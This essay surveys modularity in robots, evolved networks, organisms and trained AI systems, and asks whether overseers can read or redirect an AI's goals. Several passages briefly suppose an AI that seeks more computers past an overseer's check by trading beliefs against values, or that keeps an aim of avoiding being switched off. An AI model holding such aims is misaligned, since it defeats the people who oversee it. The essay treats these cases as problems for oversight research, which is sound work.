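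Gat's example is Alfred, the only robot in a 1993 contest to complete a task called "deliver the coffee". Its deliberator used a map to work out where the robot was and how to reach its destination, and its sequencer kept track of where the robot had already looked for the coffee pot. An engineer could have read the destination and changed it without touching the wall-following code. A short safety routine ran constantly in the controller. It slowed the robot near obstacles, stopped it when they were very close, and backed it up if it hit something while moving forward.

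This comes much closer than subsumption to what an overseer would want, because it keeps the task separate from the safety rules. But Alfred did simple things in a maze, and people wrote all of its code. Even then, practical needs changed what went in each layer. Gat would have preferred to handle collisions in the sequencer, but he put that code in the controller because backing up quickly relieved strain on the motors.

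The safety routine could also miss walls. Sonar that strikes a smooth wall at an angle can bounce away, so the wall seems to vanish. A simple wall-following program would then turn towards the wall, and the safety routine relied on the same sonars. Alfred also detected collisions from the current in its motors, but that helped only after it had hit something. Gat reduced the danger by having the robot speed up only gradually, after a run of clear readings.

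### Modules that nobody designed

Brooks and Gat chose their modules themselves. In *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, Nolfi (1996) left that choice to a search process called artificial evolution, which tries out many random neural networks, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. His robot, 55 millimetres across, had to find cylinders in a walled arena, pick them up and drop them outside.

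Nolfi compared five network designs. Three had no modules. The first connected sensors directly to motors, the second had four extra neurons in between, and the third fed some of its outputs back in as a form of memory. In the fourth, Nolfi assigned one module for when the gripper was empty and another for when it was full. In the fifth, each of the four outputs (left wheel, right wheel, pick up and release) had two competing modules, and evolution determined what each module did and when it took control.

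He evolved each design ten times, for 1,000 generations, and loaded the best network from each run into a real robot. With the competing modules, seven of the ten networks cleared all five cylinders without a mistake, compared with one or two for each of the other designs. The gap was much smaller in simulation, where every design but the simplest did well by the end, so the competing modules helped mostly with the move to a real robot.

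Nolfi argues that the winning design did better because the task often requires opposite actions in nearly identical situations. A robot facing a cylinder should approach it if the gripper is empty and turn away if the gripper is full, but only one of its seven sensor readings differs between the two cases. Switching between modules makes such an abrupt change easy. The design whose modules Nolfi had assigned himself could also switch, but it had to learn the same responses twice for all the situations in which the gripper made no difference. The winning design may also have done better because it had more than twice as many adjustable values as any other, though Nolfi thought this made his result more impressive, because evolution had more possibilities to search.

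The evolved modules were real and useful, but they failed the condition that parts should match human concepts, because they did not correspond to behaviours an observer would name. One of the most successful robots used a single module for each output except the right wheel, where it used two. It switched between those two while looking for cylinders, approaching them, avoiding walls and carrying its load. The switch depended mainly on whether an object was within about 30 millimetres and roughly 100 degrees of straight ahead. Disabling one of the two modules would have changed how the right wheel turned near objects, whatever the robot was doing, rather than removing "avoid walls" or any other nameable behaviour.

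### Evolving one layer at a time

Togelius (2003), in *Evolution of the layers in a subsumption architecture robot controller*, combined the two approaches. People decided what each layer was for, and evolution filled in the details. His simulated robot had to learn by trial and error which of two lights to approach, in an area full of obstacles.

A single network that evolved on the whole task learned nothing useful. Togelius then tried the easier problem of reaching a specified light among obstacles, using several methods:

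| Method | What evolved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | One network, with obstacles from the start | No better than chance |
| Incremental | One network, with obstacles added after 100 generations | Learned to reach the light, then largely lost the skill |
| Modularised | Two layers at the same time | Reached the light well and avoided obstacles fairly well |
| Layered | One layer for reaching the light, then a second for avoiding obstacles | Obstacle avoidance stopped improving after about five generations |

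In incremental evolution, the changes that helped the robot cope with obstacles damaged the connections that steered it towards the light, which is an example of entanglement. This couldn't happen in layered evolution, because the first layer stayed fixed while the second evolved. When Togelius let both layers keep changing, obstacle avoidance took much longer to appear.

He then added a third layer that learned which light was the right one, and it performed well within about fifteen generations. Its single output sent the robot to the green light when it was zero and to the red light when it was positive. An overseer could have watched this signal to see which light the robot was seeking, or replaced it to send the robot to the other light. Of all these robots, this one comes closest to having a goal that people can read at an interface.

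Even here, the signal showed the robot's current target, not the rule for choosing it. In the network that Togelius analysed, the rule was to start with green and switch permanently to red after a penalty. This worked because the correct light never changed during a trial. If it had changed to green after the switch, the robot would have kept going to red.

Togelius disagreed with Nolfi about whether evolution or the designer should divide up a robot's work. He argued that evolution can't take into account which abilities the robot will need later, so it may divide the present task in a way that makes them harder to add. To check whether his own division held the robot back, he let evolution add connections between the finished layers. Performance didn't improve, and fewer connections survived than expected by chance. He took this as evidence that the layered design was the best one for the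 task, but granted that evolution might not have been able to reach a very different design from that starting point. He had tested only one task, in a simple simulation, and the layered method benefited from his knowledge of how to split it. The two experiments' results are still compatible. Nolfi's modules evolved together on a single measure of success and divided the work in ways that had no names. Togelius evolved each layer on its own measure of success and then left it unchanged, so its label stayed accurate.

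### Cars that check their own driving

Some makers of self-driving cars now combine learned and separately built parts. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a learned model that generates the car's trajectory, the path it will follow over the next moments, and a separate onboard validation layer that then verifies it. Jones (2025) reports in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that Waymo published this after several deadly incidents involving pets.

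Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks, because even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, since newer rivals hope end-to-end training will let them catch up, but it also has more than 200 million driverless miles of experience.

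The chipmaker NVIDIA sells a driving system, DRIVE AV, that duplicates more of the work. NVIDIA says that in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end AI system does the core driving while a conventional safety system runs in parallel and adds "safety guardrails". It says the conventional system has its own safety-certified software for perception and planning. Both companies reverse Brooks's arrangement, in which the more sophisticated layer overrode the simpler one. In their systems, the separately built part guards against errors by the more capable, learned part, much as Hartley and Pipitone thought a low layer sometimes should.

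A check on trajectories makes oversight much easier because nobody has to understand the learned model. If the check predicts that a cyclist will be in the proposed path, it can reject the path, whatever went wrong inside the network. Engineers can also test the check separately and keep it unchanged when they retrain the model.

But a check can act only on the information it receives. If it relies on the learned model's description of the road and the model has missed the cyclist, the dangerous path will look clear. A second perception system, like NVIDIA's, helps when one system detects something the other missed. It helps less when both use the same camera and the sun is shining straight into it. Alfred's safety routine had a similar weakness, because it depended on the sonars that failed to detect walls.

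Such a check also cannot reveal the goals behind the driving. Waymo trains its large driving models to produce action sequences that are "safe, comfortable, and compliant", so the car's goals are largely encoded in the trained network, and the validation layer receives only the resulting trajectories. If the network had learned a slight preference for routes past certain shops, every trajectory could still be safe and legal, and the check would pass them all.

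## Why does modularity evolve in living things?

Living things are modular even though no engineer divided them into parts, as engineers did with Waymo's software. Many proteins contain subunits that keep working when biologists fuse them to other proteins, and changing certain genes can make a fly grow legs in place of antennae. In *Evolution of Modularity*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that this is puzzling, because programmers who use artificial evolution usually get designs that work but aren't modular. Natural evolution apparently involves some pressure towards modules that artificial evolution usually lacks. If researchers could identify that pressure, they might be able to apply it to AI.

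### How modules could arise

*The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) begins with a parable of Herbert Simon's. Two watchmakers build watches of about 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker puts it down to answer the phone. Tempus adds every part to a single assembly. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Suppose the phone has a 1% chance of ringing each time they add a part. Tempus needs 1,000 steps in a row without a call, which happens about once in 23,000 attempts. Hora needs only ten in a row to finish each assembly, which happens nine times out of ten, and he loses very little work when a call interrupts him.

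In evolution too, modular designs should improve faster, because one part can change while the parts that already work stay the same. But this benefit comes in the long run, and natural selection favours whatever helps an organism reproduce now. Biologists therefore need to explain how modules appeared before they were useful, or find some immediate benefit to having them.

In *The road to modularity*, Wagner, Pavlicev and Cheverud (2007) reviewed evidence of modules at many levels, from the structure of single molecules to the way bodily traits vary together. They thought the main open question was whether natural selection produces modules or whether mutations are biased towards them.

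Gene duplication is an example of such a bias. Copying errors sometimes duplicate a gene, and the two copies then change separately. Lorenz and colleagues cite simulations in which repeated duplication produced modular networks like that of the interacting proteins in yeast. But they also cite a study finding that the bacterium *E. coli* got most of its gene-regulating proteins from other organisms rather than through duplication. Duplication also doesn't explain why modules last. If a tangled design works as well or better, further mutations should gradually lead back to it.

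In other models, modules benefit the organism. Damage confined to one module is less likely to kill the organism, so selection for robustness can favour modules as a side effect. Bacteria that pick up foreign genes may also benefit from modularity, because a new gene is less disruptive in a genome whose parts interact weakly.

Modules are also useful in bodies with many kinds of cells, because the same genes must produce one pattern of activity in the liver and a different one in the brain. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) argue in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* that modules let a genome add a new pattern without disrupting the old ones, even if the environment never changes. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018) supports this with simulated gene networks. Modularity rose when the networks had to produce a second pattern, and rose more in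 networks with fewer connections.

### Goals that change piece by piece

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005 that modules evolve because environments change one part at a time. Animals that move to a new valley may find different food but the same air, so it helps if their guts can evolve without disturbing their lungs. Kashtan and Alon called this modularly varying goals, in which the tasks keep changing but always combine the same subtasks.

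One of their tests used a toy retina of eight pixels, four wide and two high. Certain patterns on the left half count as objects, as do slightly different patterns on the right half. A small neural network sees all eight pixels and answers yes or no. Under the "and" goal, it should answer yes if both sides contain an object. Under the "or" goal, an object on either side is enough. Both goals require the network to recognize left and right objects, and they differ only in how it should combine the two results.

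Networks that evolved under the "and" goal alone became tangled. When Kashtan and Alon switched between the two goals every few generations, the networks evolved one module for each side and a small final part that combined the results. Only that final part had to change after a switch. They found the same effect in evolving logic circuits. Even though the task changed every 20 generations, these circuits reached a given level of performance sooner than circuits with a fixed goal. According to Lorenz and colleagues, systems that started modular soon lost their modules under a fixed goal, and goals that changed at random did not produce modules.

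Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, gave a mathematical version of the idea. In their model, an organism is a matrix A, a table of connection strengths that turns inputs into outputs. Its fitness is

F = F₀ − ε‖A‖² − ‖AV − U‖²

Here F₀ is a constant, V holds the inputs, U holds the correct outputs, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The middle term penalizes strong connections, with weight ε, and the last term penalizes wrong answers.

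A case with two inputs and two outputs shows how this works when ε is small. Suppose the goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). A modular matrix, which connects each input only to its own output with strength 1, does this with a penalty of (1² + 1²)ε = 2ε. A tangled matrix, in which all four connections have strength ½, also gives the right answer, because ½ + ½ = 1. Its penalty is 4 × (½)² × ε = ε, so the tangled matrix is fitter under this goal.

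If the goal sometimes changes to turning (1, −1) into (1, −1), the tangled matrix wrongly outputs (0, 0). Only the modular matrix is right on both goals. If the goals alternate quickly, the population stays close to the modular matrix. If they stop alternating, it slowly drifts back to the tangled matrix, which saves on connections.

Wentworth gives examples from nature that fit the theory. Different bacteria have to approach or avoid different chemicals, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and movement. Ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, do a job that hardly ever changes, and most of their pieces have no obvious function of their own. The statistical evidence is more contested. Parter and colleagues found that bacteria from more variable habitats had more modular metabolic networks, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013)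 questioned that result.

### An attempt to repeat the retina experiment

A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, hoped to use this effect to make AI goals easier to oversee. Wentworth mentored the team, which described its work in the post series *Selection Theorems*. People seem to keep their goals at least partly separate from their knowledge and plans, and the team wanted to know what would make AI agents evolve their goals as submodules too.

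The team sketched how this might help. Researchers would find the goal module in an agent too weak to be dangerous, freeze that module's parameters, and then train the rest of the agent to be more capable. That training would have to favour agents that kept using the frozen module over agents that evolved a new one. The team described this scenario to explain its interest, and strongly doubted that it would work.

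The team first tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's neural-network experiment, and mostly failed. The networks evolved to be non-modular whether the goal was fixed or kept switching, and changing the mutation rate, the population size or the way of choosing parents made no difference. The team did not try the logic circuits, and it used a simpler method of choosing parents than the original experiment did.

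The paper suggested that repeated switching between the same two goals might favour a few tangled networks over modular ones. These few may need only a tiny change to go from "and" to "or", so they could adapt to that switch even faster than a modular network. They would probably do badly on a third goal, but the experiment never included one. To prevent such fine-tuning, the paper proposed drawing goals at random from a large set with shared subtasks, so that no network was given the same goal twice. It also acknowledged a simpler possibility, that its search couldn't find the modular networks.

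In June 2022 the result still had not replicated. The team published a list of ten experiments for others to try, including the logic circuits, and noted that Kashtan was willing to share the original code. One reader tried varying the goals with ordinary training instead of evolution. The network had to add two handwritten digits, and in some runs the reader kept changing how much each digit counted towards the total. The reader then swapped one digit and measured how much the activity inside the network changed relative to its size. The change averaged about 0.55 after training with varying goals and 0.68 without, which suggests that varying the goals gave slightly better separation. But there were only about four runs of each kind, and the reader wasn't satisfied with the measure.

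### A price on connections

Biologists had also doubted that changing goals could explain most natural modules, because nobody knows how many environments change in the right way or often enough. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested an explanation that doesn't depend on changing goals. Connections between neurons take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals, so natural selection may favour fewer and shorter connections and produce modules as a by-product.

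They used the retina task with the "and" goal and evolved populations of 1,000 small networks for 25,000 generations. In 50 trials, selection favoured only performance, measured as the share of all 256 possible patterns that a network answered correctly. In another 50, selection also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of a network's connections. The researchers counted this cost only a quarter of the time to keep performance more important.

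| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | None | 56% |
| Trials with one node that recognized left objects perfectly and another that did so for right objects | None | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt when "and" became "or" | 65 | 3 |
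| Median generations to adapt when "or" became "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

The adaptation results come from separate runs. These all started from networks that already answered perfectly, so neither group had a head start. Such networks were also easier to find with the cost. For the "and" goal, collecting 50 of them took 110 trials with the cost and 320 without it.

Clune and colleagues suggest that the extra constraint improved performance because it left the networks with fewer connections to get right, and because a mutation in a modular network is less likely to disturb the parts that already work.

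They also examined why selection for performance alone doesn't lead to modules. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible networks for this task, too many to check, so they searched for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity and mapped the results. Networks that performed perfectly appeared all over the map, including the region of high cost and low modularity. Selection for performance alone doesn't favor leaving that region, and many populations stayed there.

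A connection cost favors modular networks. Among the lowest-cost networks that solved the retina task perfectly, lower cost went with higher modularity. This makes sense because a network can recognize an object on the left without information from the right half. Connections between the halves are useful only near the end, when the network combines the two answers, and the connection cost tends to eliminate the others.

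Several controls support this explanation. Networks did not become modular when mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them, so the difference came from selection. Replacing the cost with a random number did not make them modular either. When the researchers shuffled the positions of the pixels, so that left pixels were no longer next to each other, the cost still raised Q to 0.35. They got similar results on logic problems, and another group got them when evolving layouts for computer chips.

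Clune and colleagues also tried switching between "and" and "or", which increased modularity. At its most effective, switching worked about as well as the connection cost, and the two together worked better than either alone. So varying goals can produce modules, despite the AI Safety Camp team's failure, but the effect seems to depend on details of the set-up, as other simulations also suggest. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), gene networks with alternating targets did not become more modular under any combination of settings the researchers tried.

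Whether modularity evolves can depend on how mutations work. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (2013) reports that modular goals led to modular structures when mutations multiplied the strength of a connection by a random factor, but not when they added a random amount. Multiplying a strength close to zero leaves it close to zero, so a useless connection stays weak. Adding random amounts keeps making useless connections stronger again.

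### Modules without subtasks, and subtasks without modules

Clune and colleagues' results are good evidence that a connection cost can produce functional modules. But even with the cost, 44% of the retina trials ended without the left and right inputs in separate modules. The cost also increased Q, though by less than on the retina task, when the network had to detect whether any four of the eight pixels were on, a task that doesn't divide into subtasks. An overseer who found blocks in one of those networks might look for each block's job, even though the blocks are there only because they save wiring.

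Conversely, networks can become more adaptable without becoming more modular. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) evolved networks to solve a logic problem built from smaller problems. In one version, they selected for low connection cost and good performance but against modularity. These networks had Q scores as low as those of networks evolved for performance alone, but they adapted faster to a new problem, and more of the smaller problems had a neuron whose output gave the answer.

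This weakens the argument that a need for quick adaptation must produce modules, since networks can adapt quickly without them. Mengistu and colleagues think the advantage may come partly or even entirely from having few connections. Even in a network with no clear modules, an overseer could find the neuron that solves a subproblem and read it, but changing that neuron might affect much of the rest of the network.

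### Genes with many effects

Modules in organisms are also not fully separate. A single gene often affects several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. In people with Marfan syndrome, for example, a fault in one gene can lengthen the limbs, displace the lens of the eye and weaken the main artery from the heart. These traits are entangled in the same sense as in a neural network, because nobody could edit that gene to change only the limbs.

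Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, is compatible with modularity. Wagner and colleagues call pleiotropy modular when a set of genes affects the same group of traits, with "few and weaker effects on other traits". This separation seems to reflect which traits have had to change independently. The front and hind limbs of mammals tend to vary together, but bats, whose front limbs have become wings, have lost that correlation. In Darwin's finches, the length and the depth of the beak depend on different molecular pathways, so a species can evolve a longer beak without a deeper one.

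Natural selection may not always reduce pleiotropy. In a standard model where every mutation affects every trait, organisms with more traits adapt more slowly, because a random change is more likely to do harm somewhere. Lorenz and colleagues describe work by Welch and Waxman showing that limiting each mutation to a few traits doesn't solve this problem. The limit speeds up adaptation if a single trait needs improving, but it may slow it down if all of them do. The model assumes that fitness changes smoothly, with no local peaks where a population could get stuck, and modules may be more useful when that isn't true.

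Lorenz and colleagues go further and say that less modular designs could perform most biological functions better. This is hard to establish for real organisms, but it fits the simulations in which modules gradually break down when the goal stays fixed. If they are right, modules survive only while something keeps favouring them.

Researchers also disagree about modularity in brains. Salatiello argues in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that modularity is critical to how efficiently people learn, and that AI developers should use it as a guiding principle. Pietraszewski and Wertz argue in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (2021) that the long debate over whether the mind consists entirely of modules is confused, and that psychologists should drop the idea of modularity. AI developers who hope to copy the brain's modules therefore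 can't rely on an agreed account of what those modules are.

### Would evolution separate a goal?

In all these explanations, selection favours something that helps the organism, such as less wiring, robustness or quick adaptation. None of them involves anyone needing to understand the result. Clune and colleagues say that their modular networks are easier to understand, and in the retina task they clearly are. This was a side effect of the task, because the division that needs the least wiring, into left and right, is also the one a person would choose. The modules that evolved in Nolfi's robots also helped the robots, but they had no simple labels like "left" and "right".

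The experiments also provide little evidence about goals in the sense that matters for oversight. In "modularly varying goals", the goal is the criterion that researchers use to select networks, which Hubinger and colleagues would call the base objective. A retina network recognizes patterns and doesn't steer towards anything. These networks evolved separate modules for skills, such as recognizing an object on the left.

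The AI Safety Camp team suggested a more direct test of goals, in which an agent would move around a simple two-dimensional world and training would keep changing its target but not the skills needed to reach it. Adding a connection cost might also help, since storing the target once could require fewer connections than building it into every movement. The team called this a vague idea that was many months away.

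If it worked, the agent would probably have a readable slot for its current target, much like the signal that sent Togelius's robot to the green or the red light. An overseer could redirect the agent by changing the target in that slot. But the tendency to pursue whatever is in the slot would have been useful throughout training, as would any other aim that helped with every target, such as avoiding being switched off. Changing the target would not push the agent to keep those constant aims in a separate place.

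## Does ordinary training create modules or blur them?

The evolved networks became modular because researchers kept switching the networks' goals or penalized their connections. Developers train most AI systems without doing either, using gradient descent on a measure of the final result. They can still divide a network into parts before training and label them "world model" and "evaluator", but end-to-end training doesn't require each part to do what its label describes.

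### Why an interface can mean anything

Call the first part of a network h and the second part g, so the network turns an input x into g(h(x)). A list of numbers passes between the two parts. Suppose h scrambles that list with a reversible operation A, and g starts by undoing it with the inverse operation, A⁻¹. The network then computes

g(A⁻¹(A(h(x)))) = g(h(x))

The scrambled network gives the same output as the original for every input, so its loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is also the same. Training that uses only the loss therefore can't distinguish the two networks.

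In the trip assistant, the world model might send the evaluator a price of 200 and an expected delay of 30. It could instead send their sum, 230, and their difference, 170. The evaluator could then recover the price by adding the two numbers and halving, and the delay by subtracting and halving. The assistant would book the same trips, but an overseer who took the first number for the price would get every price wrong.

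This shows that good performance is no evidence of an unscrambled interface. It doesn't prove that training will scramble one, but scrambling is likely if nothing discourages it. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) point out in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* that even when a task consists of independent subtasks, far more networks solve it by mixing the inputs and unmixing them later than by keeping them separate.

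### When beliefs and values trade places

The same freedom can hide a goal. Suppose an agent turns down a guaranteed option it values at 4 and takes a gamble that might win a prize. Its world model may put the chance of winning at 0.5 and its evaluator may value the prize at 10, so the gamble is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. The gamble is also worth 5 if the world model puts the chance at 1 and the evaluator values the prize at 5, so an overseer can't tell from the choice alone how much the agent values the prize.

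Suppose the prize is access to more computers, and an overseer rejects any evaluator that values this above 6. The overseer would reject the first agent and approve the second, though both go after the computers in the same situation. The agents would behave differently if an engineer installed an accurate world model in each. If the true chance of winning is 0.5, the first agent would still take the gamble, but the second would now value it at 2.5 and refuse.

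More observations help only up to a point. If someone offers both agents the same prize at a known chance of 0.75, the first should switch to the new offer, which it values at 7.5. The second should stay with the original gamble if its world model represents the new chance correctly, because 0.75 × 5 is 3.75. But its world model might double every chance of winning this prize, turning 0.75 into 1.5. The second agent would then value the offer at 7.5 and switch too. 1.5 is not a valid probability, but end-to-end training doesn't require the numbers inside a network to be probabilities.

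Blending may also be more efficient. A neutral world model has to describe every hotel in enough detail to suit any evaluator. A world model trained with a particular evaluator can sort hotels into the categories that affect that evaluator's ratings, and those categories already contain some of the evaluator's preferences. A planner can also save time by proposing only the kinds of trip that the evaluator tends to rate highly.

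### What behaviour can't settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result of this kind. They were studying whether an AI could learn what people want by watching them. People often act against their own preferences, so the AI would have to work out two things at once: a reward function R, which scores what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour, mistakes included. If π is the behaviour, the AI needs a pair for which

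p(R) = π

Any reward function can satisfy this equation, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any pair also leaves the behaviour unchanged. For example, an assistant that always books the cheapest flight may prefer low prices and choose well, or prefer high prices and reliably make the worst choice by its own standard.

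Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit the evidence equally well, doesn't help here. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program, the mirror image is about as simple as the original, since it only adds two minus signs. Some absurd pairs, such as a reward of zero and a planner that ignores it, are among the simplest. They argued less formally that a sensible account of a person is more complex, because it has to include all the person's biases. They concluded that anyone who infers preferences from behaviour needs assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that behaviour alone can't supply them.

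It helps that an overseer can look inside an AI system. If a programmer wrote the planner to choose the plan with the highest score, the overseer knows that a high score means the system favours the plan rather than disfavours it. If the planner was trained along with the rest of the system, the overseer has to find out how it uses the scores before interpreting them.

Stronger assumptions also make behaviour more informative. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a world model guides the agent, and derives limits on how well anyone could then predict its behaviour in new settings. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a procedure that recovers an agent's world model from its behaviour, with bounded error, if the agent is flexible enough in pursuing goals. That would help with the gamble, because an overseer who knew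 the agent's beliefs could work out more about its values. But the procedure recovers only what the agent expects to happen, not which goals it would pursue if nobody assigned it any.

### Training the parts separately

The most direct remedy is to train the world model on facts before connecting it to anything else. If the events it rates at 0.5 happen about half the time, that number has a meaning independent of the evaluator. Engineers can then freeze the world model and train the rest. An agent that takes the gamble at a chance of 0.5 must now value the prize at more than 8, so the evaluator's number becomes informative, provided the planner uses it in the ordinary way.

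Researchers have tried something similar with concept bottleneck models. These networks first predict concepts that people have named, such as how aggressive a tumour looks under a microscope, and then use only those predictions to give a final answer, such as a treatment. A doctor can check the concepts and correct any that are wrong. Developers often train both parts together on a combined loss:

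loss = λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the final answer)

The number λ sets how much weight training gives the concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, tested its effect on an artificial task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the right answer was "yes" if either was present. With λ at 1, the network's number for the first concept also carried information about the second concept and the answer. With λ at 0.01, that number followed the final answer more closely than the concept it was named after.

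Researchers call this leakage. It can occur even if the network gets every concept right. For example, values of 0.7 and 0.9 both count as "yes", so the difference between them can carry other information. According to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect performance. One test is to predict the final answer from the network's concept values, and then from the true concepts. If the network's values predict it better, they contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

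Parisini and colleagues describe why this could be dangerous. The right treatment for a cancer depends on whether it has spread, which a biopsy of one tumour doesn't show. If training has encoded clues about spread in the number for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade will also change those clues, and the recommended treatment may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

Training the two parts separately, and rounding each concept to yes or no, prevents leakage but usually lowers accuracy. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) reports that joint training often performs best, while independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meanings but tends to perform worse. This is partly because the second part learns from perfect concepts and then has to work with the first part's imperfect predictions. Developers can reduce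 this mismatch by training the second part on those predictions while keeping the first part fixed.

A more basic limit is that the named concepts may leave out something the task needs. Some designs therefore let information bypass the concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that closing such a bypass can make performance substantially worse. Designers would have the same reason to add a bypass around a separately trained world model if its outputs omitted something useful. The evaluator has a further problem, because no facts about the world show how much a prize should be worth. People can train it on their own judgements, but those are harder to check than a forecast.

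### Modules that don't do their named jobs

Separate training also helps when the modules have jobs like "find" and "count". *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) studied networks that answer questions by running small trained modules in order. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, one module should find the dogs, another should keep only the black ones, and a third should count each group.

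The researchers had people mark what each module should have produced and compared this with its actual output. When training used only the final answer, the modules often did other jobs. In one case the network correctly answered "false", but its "find" module had missed a dog that wasn't black because it was already doing part of the filtering. Someone who read the sequence of steps would have been misled about how the network reached its answer.

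The "count" module caused problems when it was too capable. One version had direct access to the image features, so it could do some of the finding and filtering itself, and the other modules got less useful feedback. A simpler version, with fewer than 300 parameters and no access to those features, left that work to the other modules. Using the simpler version and adding some direct training of "find" and "filter" made the modules' outputs much closer to their labels, with little loss of accuracy. This gives some support to Armstrong's demand for narrow modules, since a module that is more capable than its task requires could take over other modules' work.

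### When separate parts specialize

Supervising every module requires knowing what each should do. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) ran a large early experiment, reported in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, to test whether modules would specialize appropriately without being assigned roles. They trained about 20,000 small models on artificial tasks built from between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest kind of task, a model received two numbers and a label for the rule to apply, and each rule combined the numbers with different weights. The modular networks had one module per rule, so ideally each module would handle a different rule.

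The researchers compared four designs. The first was a single network without modules. The second had modules and learned to choose among them using all the input. The third chose modules using only the rule's label, so the two numbers couldn't affect the choice. In the fourth, the researchers assigned each rule to its own module.

Networks whose modules were assigned to rules in advance usually did best, especially with many rules. Networks that had to learn the assignment beat the single network, but often only slightly. Gradient descent on the task didn't find the ideal division, even though that division would have improved performance. Some modules were hardly used while others handled several rules. This got worse as the number of rules grew, and giving the network only the rule's label helped just a little. Mittal and colleagues didn't tune the training settings for each model, so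 tuning them might narrow the gap.

Béna and Goodman used their two-digit networks to study what makes modules specialize. Modules specialized less when the two digits were often the same, because a module could usually predict one digit from the other. Giving each module its own digit made specialization more likely. When both modules received both digits, they specialized mainly if each was too small to read two digits alone.

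Specialization could also vary from moment to moment. It dropped as soon as modules with many connections between them began to communicate. It continued to fall when the images were noisy, which made it useful for the modules to keep exchanging information. If only one digit was visible, the module meant for the other digit began to process the visible one too.

These results are discouraging for the trip assistant, because its world model and evaluator would process the same trips, exchange a lot of information, and probably have capacity to spare. A task with separate parts isn't enough to produce separate modules, either. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* reports that networks that had to remember two independent things developed neurons that responded to a mixture of both, unless training penalized information shared between the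 two groups of neurons.

### Modules spread across many neurons

A network may keep its functions separate even when every neuron serves several of them. Suppose one task needs a quantity a, another needs b, and two neurons have activities a + b and a − b. Switching off either neuron harms both tasks. But the sum of the activities depends only on a, and the difference only on b, so an engineer could remove one quantity and leave the other intact. Each quantity lies along a direction in the network's activity, and a set of such directions spans a subspace.

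In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for separate subspaces in networks of 256 neurons trained on 11 simple tasks. They mainly compared two unrelated tasks: responding in the direction opposite a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. For each task, they found a part of the activity that was enough to perform it, then switched off each part in turn.

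Their separation score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops. If switching off part A lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task 1 and 10 on task 2, while switching off part B lowers it by 50 on task 2 and 5 on task 1, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. A negative result counts as zero.

The researchers trained one set of networks with the softplus activation, which gives each neuron a positive output, and another with tanh, which keeps outputs between −1 and 1.

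| How they divided the activity | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By direction, after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By direction, after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A rotation keeps the directions at right angles, while a general linear map can also stretch them and change the angles between them. The tanh networks did keep the two tasks partly separate, although earlier researchers had concluded from the neurons that such networks lacked modular structure.

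Even flexible maps could not make every pair of tasks look separate in these experiments. For pairs of tasks that shared some of their work, the tanh networks never scored above 0.002, even with the best settings. In other networks, which judged either motion or colour, the learned maps averaged 0.26, while random maps with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001. The failure to separate overlapping tasks matters for oversight because predicting what a plan will do and judging whether it is good may share a lot of work.

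In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues also found a single direction from which they could predict the strength of the motion signal quite accurately. Removing that direction changed the networks' accuracy by less than half a percentage point. An overseer who reads a network without changing it could likewise find a direction that tracks a goal but that the system's behaviour doesn't depend on.

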